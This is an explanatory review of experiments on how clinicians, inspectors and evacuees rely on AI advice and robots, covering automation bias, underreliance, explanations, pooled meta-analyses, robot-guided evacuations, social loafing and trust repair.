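The experiment used Joint Activity Testing, a method that Morey, Rayo and others at Ohio State University have developed since 2020. Testers choose a set of increasingly challenging cases, measure how well people and the technology perform together on each one, and plot this joint performance against the challenge. According to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, the graphs show how a team balances speed and accuracy as the work gets harder. A curve that drops suddenly shows that the team is brittle. In the nursing experiment, one source of challenge was how misleading the AI's prediction was.

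An average could hide the problem, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose every prediction either improves performance by 60% or worsens it by 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges. If nine predictions in ten improve it, average performance rises by about 43%, and a hospital that looks only at the average will probably buy the tool. But with one patient in ten, its nurses will do much worse than they would without it. The average change stays positive until about 36% of the predictions are misleading. Most real predictions would fall between these extremes, but an average can still hide large losses whenever they are rare and gains are common.

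An average can still be useful for deciding whether a tool does more good than harm, provided it gives more weight to more serious errors. An accuracy score counts a missed emergency and a false alarm equally.

Morey and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for AI in safety-critical work, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). Organisations should test people and AI together, and the tests should cover the full range of the AI's performance, from strong to weak. The researchers also warn against relying only on patching the failures that tests reveal, because no test finds every failure and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather help professionals recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

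This kind of testing is slow and expensive, and it requires expertise. Testers choose how many misleading cases to include, so their results show what happens when the AI is wrong but not how often it will be wrong on a particular ward. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say the method should help testers anticipate situations they did not explicitly test. It probably does this better when those situations are difficult in the same way as the tested ones.

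### When the evidence contradicts the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians received feedback to help them discover that a prediction was wrong, unlike the nurses in Morey's experiment. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same for everyone. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

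In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was 70 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

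In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

One reason may be that physicians who followed the labels saw little evidence against them. A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients sees only about three untreated patients, which is too few to learn how many would recover without the drug. In hospitals, nurses who intervene every time the AI warns them can face the same difficulty, because they cannot easily tell which patients would have recovered anyway.

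Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have behaved sensibly. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and no one told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Doctors also learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the treatment decisions better than the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. It's also unclear whether the effect depended on AI. The same researchers had found a similar pattern among members of the public in a study that did not present the classification as coming from an AI, so people may respond this way to any official-looking label.

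In the first experiment, the researchers expected the labels to influence physicians more if they thought the AI was reliable or liked AI in general. They found no significant evidence of this, which adds to doubts about whether trust, at least as questionnaires measure it, explains reliance.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), measured trust and reliance separately for every case. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each considered 21 short patient descriptions, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated how much they trusted it. They then learned whether it was correct, and gained or lost points.

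Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 50% of them. They also rejected 16% of the correct ones. Many therefore seem to have noticed that something was wrong without acting on it.

These figures are rough. Choudhury and colleagues counted the 50 cases with no recorded decision as rejections, which may make underreliance look slightly more common than it was and overreliance slightly less common. They recruited participants through an online panel and did not check their licences. The experiment also had no condition without advice, and the AI was wrong more than half the time, a higher error rate than any hospital would knowingly accept.

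### The cost of rejecting good advice

Overreliance looks like the bigger problem in this pilot, but only because the AI was so often wrong. If the AI had been right in 95 cases out of 100, and clinicians had still accepted half of its wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of its correct ones, they would have accepted two or three wrong recommendations and rejected about 15 correct ones. At those rates, the two mistakes would be equally common if the AI were right about 75% of the time.

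Clinicians would probably behave differently with a better AI, and rejecting correct advice does no harm if they reach the right answer anyway. But underreliance matters more as AI improves, and AI now outperforms physicians on many diagnostic tests, including those in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). When physicians ignore such a system, some patients don't get the correct diagnosis it offered.

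*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, that gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model as well as the usual reference materials, and the rest had only the usual materials. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

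The physicians with access to the model therefore gained very little of its potential benefit. They may have disbelieved its answers or failed to ask it the right questions. The scores don't show which, but the difference matters because physicians who disbelieve correct answers need evidence of the model's accuracy, while those who ask poor questions need practice or a better-designed tool.

Underreliance may also be harder to notice. Investigators can point to bad advice as a cause when a doctor follows it, but if a doctor ignores good advice and misses a disease, the error may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis unless somebody checks what the AI recommended. Fear of blame could push doctors towards either mistake, though *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a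 malpractice suit.

Inexperienced staff seem to have the most to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, diagnoses suggested by language models helped less experienced physicians identify rare blood diseases, but specialists did no better with them. The specialists may have ignored useful suggestions or already known the answers. Biased responses from the models greatly reduced the gains. In Dratsch's study, inexperienced radiologists did worst when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that the staff who benefit most from an AI will also use it most safely.

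### Do explanations help?

The most popular remedy for both kinds of mistake is to have the AI explain its advice. In principle, a person who understands the reasons can follow good advice and reject bad advice. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which factory workers inspected products for defects. Some workers saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw heatmaps, which coloured the parts of the picture that had influenced the prediction. The workers with heatmaps inspected more accurately.

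*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats of explanation. In the experiment, 101 radiologists in the United States diagnosed 20 real cases from a description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step account of how the model reached its diagnosis.

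Radiologists who read the step-by-step account were 12 percentage points more accurate than the control group. The improvements with the other formats were smaller and not statistically significant. The list of five did worst when the AI was wrong, even though it showed alternatives. Radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI's first choice in 63% to 80% of such cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw the bare diagnosis and 30% for those who read the step-by-step account.

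These last two figures complicate the conclusion that step-by-step explanations help radiologists catch errors, because those who saw a bare diagnosis repeated the AI's errors about as often. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because the AI was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues found that the step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. The format had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases that the AI got right in every format or wrong in every format. As they point out, that comparison leaves out the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

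Other experiments found no benefit. The annotations in the nursing experiment served as a kind of explanation but did not reliably protect nurses from bad predictions. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, in patients' recordings. The AI alone did about as well as a human expert. On average, experts scored no better with AI assistance than alone, on a measure that counts both missed and falsely marked arousals.

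Explanations may work best when people can check them against something they can see. An inspector can look at the area a heatmap marks and see whether there is a scratch. A nurse who sees a highlighted pulse must still decide whether that pulse is dangerous for this patient, which is the question the AI got wrong. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the conflicting results, but researchers could test it by giving people equally detailed explanations that differ in how easy they are to check.

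### Withholding advice, judging first and training

An AI can also report its confidence, or make no prediction when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested the effect of making no prediction on clinicians, who first judged three patient cases without AI and then six with it. In three of the six, the system had flagged its prediction as potentially harmful. Some clinicians saw these predictions anyway, while others learned that the AI had declined to make one.

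Withholding the doubtful predictions reduced the damage from automation bias overall, but it also led clinicians to miss more conditions. Perhaps they took the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A hospital that wants to use this approach should check which errors it prevents and which it adds. If the missed conditions are dangerous, patients could be worse off even though clinicians make fewer mistakes in total.

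Clinicians could also commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice. In Morey's experiment, this might have preserved the nurses' correct first impressions of easy cases. In Vinas and colleagues' experiment, the physicians saw the label first, which the researchers say is the most common arrangement in practice. Evidence on judging first is limited. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of healthcare teams and found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. This doesn't settle whether clinicians should judge first, because the AI may be the one that hands over the case.

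Another way to keep people's judgements independent is to not show them the AI's advice, and to have someone else, or a computer, combine their diagnoses with the AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AI made different errors. The study used written cases. A hospital would need time to collect several opinions, so the method could work for reading scans overnight, but hardly for a patient who has just stopped breathing.

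Practising with an AI's help may teach people something they retain without it, at least in the short term. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants practised diagnosing cancer and then diagnosed further cases. Some had an AI's help during practice, some during the later cases, some during both and some not at all. Those who had help only during the later cases were 7.7 percentage points more accurate than those who never had it. Those who had help only during practice were 3.2 points more accurate, although the true improvement could plausibly be close to zero. Over years of use, AI help could instead erode people's skills.

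### What the pooled results show

Results vary so much between experiments that a hospital or factory could find one to support almost any decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. It expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much scores vary. A *g* of −0.23 means that the team scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whatever it was compared with.

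| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Team and person alone | +0.64 |
| Team and better partner, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Team and better partner, decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Team and better partner, creating something such as text | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| Team and better partner, when the person was better | +0.46 |
| Team and better partner, when the AI was better | −0.54 |

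On average, AI helped people, but the team did worse than the better of the two alone. In one of the pooled studies, by Cabrera and colleagues, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. The people who couldn't spot fake reviews presumably couldn't spot the AI's mistakes either, and overruled it when it was right.

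In more than 95% of the pooled human–AI systems, a person made the final decision. The loss of 0.54 when the AI was better therefore partly measures underreliance. This doesn't mean a hospital should remove the clinician. If the law or professional rules require one, the comparison with a clinician working alone is more relevant, and in that comparison the AI clearly helped. The experiments also measured only some aspects of performance, such as accuracy, and clinicians may notice things that these scores leave out.

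Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people explanations or the AI's confidence had no significant effect. They recommend that researchers pay more attention to how people and AI divide the work, for instance by giving the AI only the parts it does clearly better than people. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their results were positive on average, but too few to rule out chance.

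The pooled experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so their AI systems are much weaker than current ones. Many participants were students or online workers. The results also varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Still, the healthcare studies pooled by Liu and colleagues had similar results. According to Qian, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

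In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that such averages are too pessimistic because the experiments rarely gave people a chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that the typical study had a single session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten gave participants the right answer after each case.

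In the studies with this feedback, teams did slightly better than the better partner (*g* = 0.12), and in those without it they did slightly worse (−0.17), although neither effect is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice (*g* = 0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without it). Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether they were right to believe them. This could explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no effect of explanations overall.

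The argument is plausible but still needs a direct test. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not to, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Only 24 of the results combined feedback with explanations. Feedback also isn't always enough. In the experiments by Vinas and by Choudhury, participants learned the outcome of every case and still followed a lot of bad advice.

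Berger and colleagues offer a possible reason. People learn well from accurate, prompt feedback if something in each case helps them predict the right answer. The physicians in Vinas's experiments saw whether each patient recovered, but patients could recover without the drug or fail to recover with it. Choudhury's participants had exact feedback, but learning that the AI was wrong about one patient may not have helped them recognise a later mistake about a patient with a different disease.

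Workplaces also differ in how quickly people learn whether the AI was right. An electrical test might show a factory inspector within minutes whether the AI was right to reject a part. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a mammogram that the AI classified as normal showed an early cancer, and may never find out if the patient goes to another hospital.

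## Experiments with people working beside robots

People who work beside a robot may learn about its mistakes much sooner than a radiologist learns about an AI system's, because the robot can hit them. They also have less time to react than a nurse, who can reread a risk score before acting on it. If a robot arm swings the wrong way at one metre per second, a fitter 60 centimetres away has 0.6 seconds to get out of its path.

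To stay safe, the fitter has to judge how close the arm will come, when it will start and where it is going. Designers can make these judgments easier. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025) calls a movement legible if someone who has seen only part of it can tell what the robot is about to do. The paper treats smooth movements as more predictable than jerky ones, probably because human arms also move smoothly.

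Robots have injured workers, but researchers cannot put volunteers at serious risk in experiments, so they mostly measure whether people follow a robot, how well people check its work and how people move around it.

### A robot guide in a staged fire

Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), 26 participants each followed a robot to a conference room. The robot went straight there for 13 participants and took a roundabout route for the other 13. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the robot going into the wrong room and circling twice. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and most of the volunteers were students.

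The researchers did not tell the participants that there would be an emergency. While the participants were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by, and all 26 followed its directions.

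The researchers then tested worse robot failures on 16 more people. In one version, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed six people to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo Australia, two of the six squeezed past the furniture, two stood with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said they wouldn't trust the robot again. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three used the marked exit.

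These results surprised the researchers because people in their online experiments had usually abandoned a robot after one mistake. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people were asked to find their way out of virtual mazes, and the trust they reported fell by 53% when the robot guided them badly. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) used a virtual office and a procedure much like that of the staged fire. There, 71% of people followed a robot that had taken them straight to the meeting room, but only 24% followed one that had taken a detour.

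How the robot guides people and what other people do also matter. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes a virtual experiment in which the robot either led people all the way to an exit or directed them from one robot to the next. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way.

| Experiment | Followed a robot that had guided them well | Followed a robot that had made a mistake |
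|---|---|---|
| Real building, staged fire | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Virtual office | 71% | 24% |
| Virtual, robot leads all the way | 75% | 60% |
| Virtual, robot leads, crowd runs the other way | 45% | under 12% |
| Virtual, robots direct people in turn | 27% | 19% |
| Virtual, robots direct people in turn, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

With a sample of only thirteen people, the true share who would follow a faulty robot in the real building could be as low as about 75%, which is still far above the 24% in the virtual office.

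One objection is that participants knew they were in an experiment and assumed that nobody would put them in danger. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* reports that they gave the emergency low scores for realism. Someone who doesn't believe in the fire sees no danger in following the robot, and may do so out of curiosity or to please the researchers. Disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because the online participants knew they were safe and most of them ignored the robot after its detour. But they also had no physical robot or nearby researcher to be polite to.

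Wagner also describes a study by Booth and colleagues in which students didn't know they were taking part in an experiment. Shortly after the students had received security warnings, a robot asked them to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. Fifteen students later said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, but 13 of them had let it in. So people may comply with a robot even when they have no reason to think an experimenter is protecting them.

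The reason they comply is less clear. Robinette's team suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* proposes that danger makes people rely on a robot more, or that they shift responsibility to it. The danger explanation fits poorly with the low realism scores. Attention may also have played a part, because few participants noticed the exit sign and many concentrated on the robot.

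Later work has moved this kind of experiment into virtual reality headsets. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered study that repeated an evacuation experiment first staged in a physical building. People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot closely matched the original results. Headsets are therefore a reasonable substitute for a staged emergency, though the study can't show that either resembles a real one. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, designed a version in which participants first practise leaving by any exit they like, so that if they still follow the robot past marked exits, it won't be because they thought they had to.

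### Checking circuit boards after a robot

Others can see when a worker follows a robot, but a worker who checks a robot's output can rely on it too much without realizing it and without anyone else noticing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether this happens because of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

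Social loafing depends partly on norms. A team may expect every member to check carefully, but it can't easily enforce that if nobody knows who missed a defect. Researchers have found that people in human teams loaf more when nobody can evaluate individual contributions, when a colleague performs well and when the members' work overlaps. In an earlier experiment with two human inspectors, the second checked less often over time if the first made almost no errors, and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

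Cymek and colleagues gave 42 students 320 pictures of circuit boards containing 96 defects. The pictures were blurred, and participants revealed small areas by moving a mouse, which let the researchers measure where they searched and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The others saw red marks around defects and believed that a robot arm had made them while inspecting the same boards. The researchers had prepared the marks in advance, and the arm only moved a webcam over some boards behind a partition. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but in the last 80 they left out five of the 24 defects.

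Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups searched about 90% of each picture, spent about the same time on it, and gave similar ratings of their effort and their responsibility for the task. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the second group may have looked at the defects without paying enough attention to see them, as pilots sometimes look at a cockpit display without realising that the aircraft is in the wrong mode.

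The evidence is modest. The researchers predicted less searching but did not find it. Their test of missed defects also seems to count only differences in the expected direction, and a test that allowed for either direction would not reach the usual 5% significance level. The experiment also doesn't establish that the cause was social. No group received the same marks from a human colleague or from ordinary software, so the students may instead have relied too much on an accurate aid. They had also seen 72 marked defects in a row and no unmarked ones. In an earlier study that Cymek and colleagues describe, people who packed gift bags with a robot tended to report less effort but worked as fast and as accurately as people who packed alone.

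Even with this loss, the second inspection was worth doing. The robot correctly marked 91 of the 96 defects, and people working alone found about 77 (80%). If the students kept all the robot's correct marks, the team found about 94.3, more than either found alone, which is complementarity. But a manager who assumed that people check as well after a robot as they do alone would expect only 0.8 defects to get through, and the actual number was 1.7. In the terms of the ward example, the share of the machine's misses that the person also misses (*c*) rose from about 0.15 to 0.34.

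Making the robot more reliable could increase loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that earlier studies found no loafing with moderately reliable human partners, and that people sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor one. A factory could instead hide the robot's marks until the inspector has finished. This would have added little time in Cymek's experiment, because the marks didn't speed up the search.

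### Distance, timing and a robot that doesn't answer

People expect a colleague to keep a reasonable distance, take turns and respond when called. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, describe an experiment by their group in which robots failed to respond. Each of 22 participants searched an area of about 200 square metres with two robots on wheels, which they could call over to help. In one condition, the researchers interrupted communication so that the robots did not come, and one participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead."

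In interviews, participants said that a robot that stayed nearby became "part of the team", but that being ignored by a robot was more frustrating when it was nearby. Designers therefore need to consider what a robot does when deciding how close it should be. The researchers also found that changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. They suspect that losing trust made it harder to coordinate, though poor coordination could also have reduced trust.

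Campagna and colleagues varied a robot's distance and timing in an experiment with 14 students and research staff. Each participant held a beaker 16 times while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which they believed was a hazardous chemical. The arm took 5 to 10 seconds to reach the beaker, stayed 52 to 65 centimetres from the person and poured from different heights. After each new movement, participants chose whether it or their preferred movement so far gave them more trust in the robot.

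Participants tended to prefer robot movements that matched the speed of their own hand. They also moved around more when the robot moved in ways they preferred, and some stood almost still when it didn't. A supervisor could easily mistake that stillness for calm. Smoother movements did not consistently increase trust, perhaps because people found them slow.

Neither experiment had a robot deliberately crowd people or cut in on their turn, so they provide little evidence about serious breaches of these norms. A robot that breaks an expectation may also change people's trust more than their behaviour. Robinette, Howard and Wagner cite an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people carried out a robot's unusual requests even after it had made errors.

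### Estimating trust from movement

If movement reflects trust, a robot could estimate a worker's trust during the job without asking the worker. Campagna and colleagues trained several machine learning models to do this. For each pair of robot movements, the models predicted which one the person had preferred, based on differences in measures such as the person's reaction time, attention to the task and head movement. The best model was right 84% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

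That figure probably overstates how well the model would work in a factory. The experiment produced only 210 comparisons, so the researchers added 630 artificial ones, which they labelled according to the most similar real cases. They seem to have done this before setting aside test data. If so, the test data included artificial cases, some with labels copied from real cases in the training data. Data from the same person could also appear in both training and testing, so the result doesn't show that the model would work for a new worker.

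The same movements also meant different things in different people. One participant paid more attention to the task when they trusted the robot's movements, and another paid less. A robot that applied the same rule to both would misjudge one of them, so Campagna and colleagues recommend a personal model for each worker.

The researchers did not test whether people with higher estimated trust made fewer mistakes, noticed faults sooner or avoided more collisions. They plan to let robots adjust their movements to increase estimated trust. That could make work more comfortable, but across the whole group, people generally preferred movements during which they paid less attention to the task, so these adjustments could lead workers to stop watching the robot. Before using such a system, a factory should test whether people still notice when the arm does something wrong.

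### Repairing trust

Much of the research on robots' mistakes is about how to regain people's trust afterwards. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, a robot guide that had taken a detour either apologised for the delay or promised to be a better guide. When it did this right after the detour, people were not significantly more likely to follow it in a later emergency. When it waited until the emergency, about as many people followed it as followed a robot that had made no mistake.

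The effect of timing was clearer for promises than for apologies, where the difference between early and late messages was not statistically significant. The researchers excluded 131 people, mainly for failing to identify the robot's message afterwards. These people may have been the least likely to respond to the message, so excluding them probably made the messages look more effective.

Other studies have reached different conclusions. A 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert, summarised by Webb and Hunt, found that no method was consistently best. Apologies tend to work better soon after a mistake, and explanations work less well when the mistake is severe. The results may differ partly because the experiments asked people to do different things next. Robinette's participants had to decide within seconds whether to follow the robot, so a message at that moment was hard to ignore.

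For safety, it matters more whether the repaired trust is justified. The robot's apologies and promises contained no evidence that it had improved. In another condition, the robot also persuaded people to follow it by saying "This exit is closer", although the exit was about as far away as the marked one. A message that increases reliance without improving the robot can leave people worse off.

A better test would measure whether people rely on the robot in the right cases, which the task in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) makes possible. Participants sorted medicines and decided, for each delivery, whether to let a hospital robot go by itself or steer it by remote control. The robot succeeded by itself 75% of the time, and participants knew how complex each delivery was. If complex deliveries fail more often, a good explanation would persuade people to let the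 robot make the simple ones by itself and to steer it through the rest. If an apology persuaded them to let the robot make every delivery by itself, a quarter would fail.

### Keeping trust good enough

Webb and Hunt argue that repairing trust after a mistake is not enough, because a team can also have too little trust when the task changes, even if nobody has made a mistake. For example, firefighters may be happy to let a slow robot map an empty building by itself, but want much more assurance before letting an unreliable drone fly near civilians.

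Webb and Hunt therefore propose keeping trust at a level that is good enough for the current task, which they call "trust satisficing". A team could raise people's trust, for example through explanations or successful work, or lower it with a timely warning that the robot is reaching its limits. The team can also have a person take more control, so that the task requires less trust. They want teams to agree before a mission on when this should happen and who is responsible for what. Some decisions, such as whether to continue a search or help someone escape, should go to a person however well the robot has performed.

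Unlike an apology, taking more control of the robot limits what it can do wrong, but it also takes up somebody's attention. A firefighter can't search a room while steering a drone, and one who rarely steers it may do it badly, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

"Good enough" is also hard to define. In the staged fire, participants trusted the robot enough to follow it away from the nearest known exit. A team that aimed only for cooperation would count that as a success. The target therefore has to depend on the robot's ability in the situation, and somebody has to measure that ability separately from people's trust. Webb and Hunt offer an outline rather than a tested system, and say the measures of trust it relies on need more research.

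### From the laboratory to a factory shift

Most of these experiments recruited students or online volunteers for a single session. Cymek and colleagues excluded one person because he regularly worked with electronic parts. An experienced inspector might spot defects that students miss, but might also no longer expect the robot to miss any. The students encountered the robot's first error after about an hour. On a production line, a robot might make no noticeable errors for weeks, giving people much longer to lose the habit of looking closely.

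Cymek and colleagues expect social loafing to be stronger at work, because laboratory participants assume someone is observing them. That is plausible, but inspectors also have reasons for care that students lack, such as complaints from customers or a supervisor who traces a defect back to them. A factory could test this by putting a few boards with known defects on the line after the robot has passed them, and counting how many the inspectors catch at the start and end of a shift.

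The evacuation results are harder to transfer to factories. Factory workers know the building, have practised leaving it and can see which way their colleagues go. In the virtual experiment, far fewer people followed the robot when a crowd ran the other way. Visitors and new staff are more like Robinette's participants. Virtual reality can help researchers test more of these situations, but Wagner reports mixed results from physical experiments that tried to confirm simulation results. A headset also can't reproduce the weight of a real robot arm or the injury it could cause.

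Fatigue could be a particular problem for trust estimates based on movement. Campagna's participants each poured salt 16 times, whereas a worker might repeat a task hundreds of times in a day. A tired worker may react more slowly towards the end of a shift. The robot could mistake this for a loss of trust and change its movements when the worker needs a break.

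## Simulated teams: how people and AI talk under pressure

A factory worker who sees a robot arm swing too close can step back without telling anyone. In intensive care or a search for survivors, one person often notices the danger and another has to act on it, so safety also depends on what people tell each other. Experiments with one person and one AI system can't measure this communication between people, but they supply much of the evidence on human–AI teams. At least 28 of the 54 studies that Hughes and Habli classified concerned such pairs. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 papers, deliberately included them too.

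In *There is No "AI" in Teams*, Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021) require a team to have at least three members, two of them human, because a third member changes the whole network of interactions. Two members have one line of communication, three have three, and four clinicians with one AI system have ten. In a pair, whoever reads the AI's output usually makes the decision too. In a larger team, the person who reads the output may not pass it on, or may tell a colleague who already knows instead of the one who needs it.

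Team experiments need many participants because each team gives only one result. A study of 180 clinicians in teams of four, for example, has 45 results to compare. Researchers therefore try to learn as much as they can from recordings of each team. Simulated emergencies let every team face the same problem without putting a patient at risk.

### How researchers code a conversation

To turn a recording into data through event sampling, an observer categorizes each distinct remark or action and notes who did it, whom it was aimed at and when. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, used five categories for intensive care teams: consulting a colleague, consulting the AI, reading other equipment, proposing a new hypothesis about the diagnosis, and speaking up with a doubt. One observer coded all the recordings, and another independently coded a random tenth of the data.

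Cohen's kappa measures how well two observers agree after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two observers agree on 90% of events but would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.8. In this study, kappa ranged from 0.69 for reading other equipment to 0.91 for consulting the AI, and was 0.79 for speaking up. These values indicate good agreement, though observers can agree on a category that misses something important.

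Lag sequential analysis then tests whether one kind of event follows another more or less often than expected by chance. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 events, including 200 consultations of the AI and 60 doubts. If the events came in random order, a doubt would directly follow about 12 of the consultations. If a doubt follows 18 of them instead, a standard formula gives a *z* of about 2.0. A value above 1.96 means the sequence is significantly more common than expected by chance, and one below −1.96 means it is significantly less common.

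A larger *z* does not always mean a stronger pattern, because *z* also grows with the amount of data. With half as many events in the same proportions, *z* would be only 1.4. The analysis can also miss slow reactions, because Bienefeld and colleagues looked only at the next event. If a nurse studied a screen, answered a question and then voiced a doubt, the doubt would not count as following the screen.

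### Intensive care teams and a ventilator

The 180 physicians and nurses in the study worked at a large Swiss teaching hospital and were attending their yearly simulation training. Bienefeld and colleagues randomly assigned them to 45 teams of four, and each team treated a mannequin for one of three emergencies: a heart attack with a disturbed heart rhythm, multiple injuries with a collapsed lung, or septic shock. Two senior physicians scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist of 29 to 34 items.

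The AI was an adaptive ventilator, which continuously adjusts a patient's breathing support using measurements such as oxygen levels and lung mechanics. All the participants had at least six months' experience with it. Clinicians consulted it by opening tabs on its screen and looking for patterns in the data, often while adjusting the settings. Because the ventilator didn't talk, the study concerns what people say to each other after looking at an AI system.

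The observers coded 9,850 events. Bienefeld and colleagues split the teams at the median score and found that the better teams did not consult the ventilator significantly more or less often than the others (16.5 and 19.1 times per 20 minutes). Nor did they voice significantly more doubts (5.7 and 4.7) or propose significantly more hypotheses (14.0 and 11.6). With only 45 teams, the study could have missed real differences of this size. But the teams did seem to differ in what came straight after a consultation:

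| Sequence | *z* in 22 better teams | *z* in 23 other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the AI, then propose a hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consult the AI, then voice a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consult a colleague, then propose a hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Consult a colleague, then voice a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

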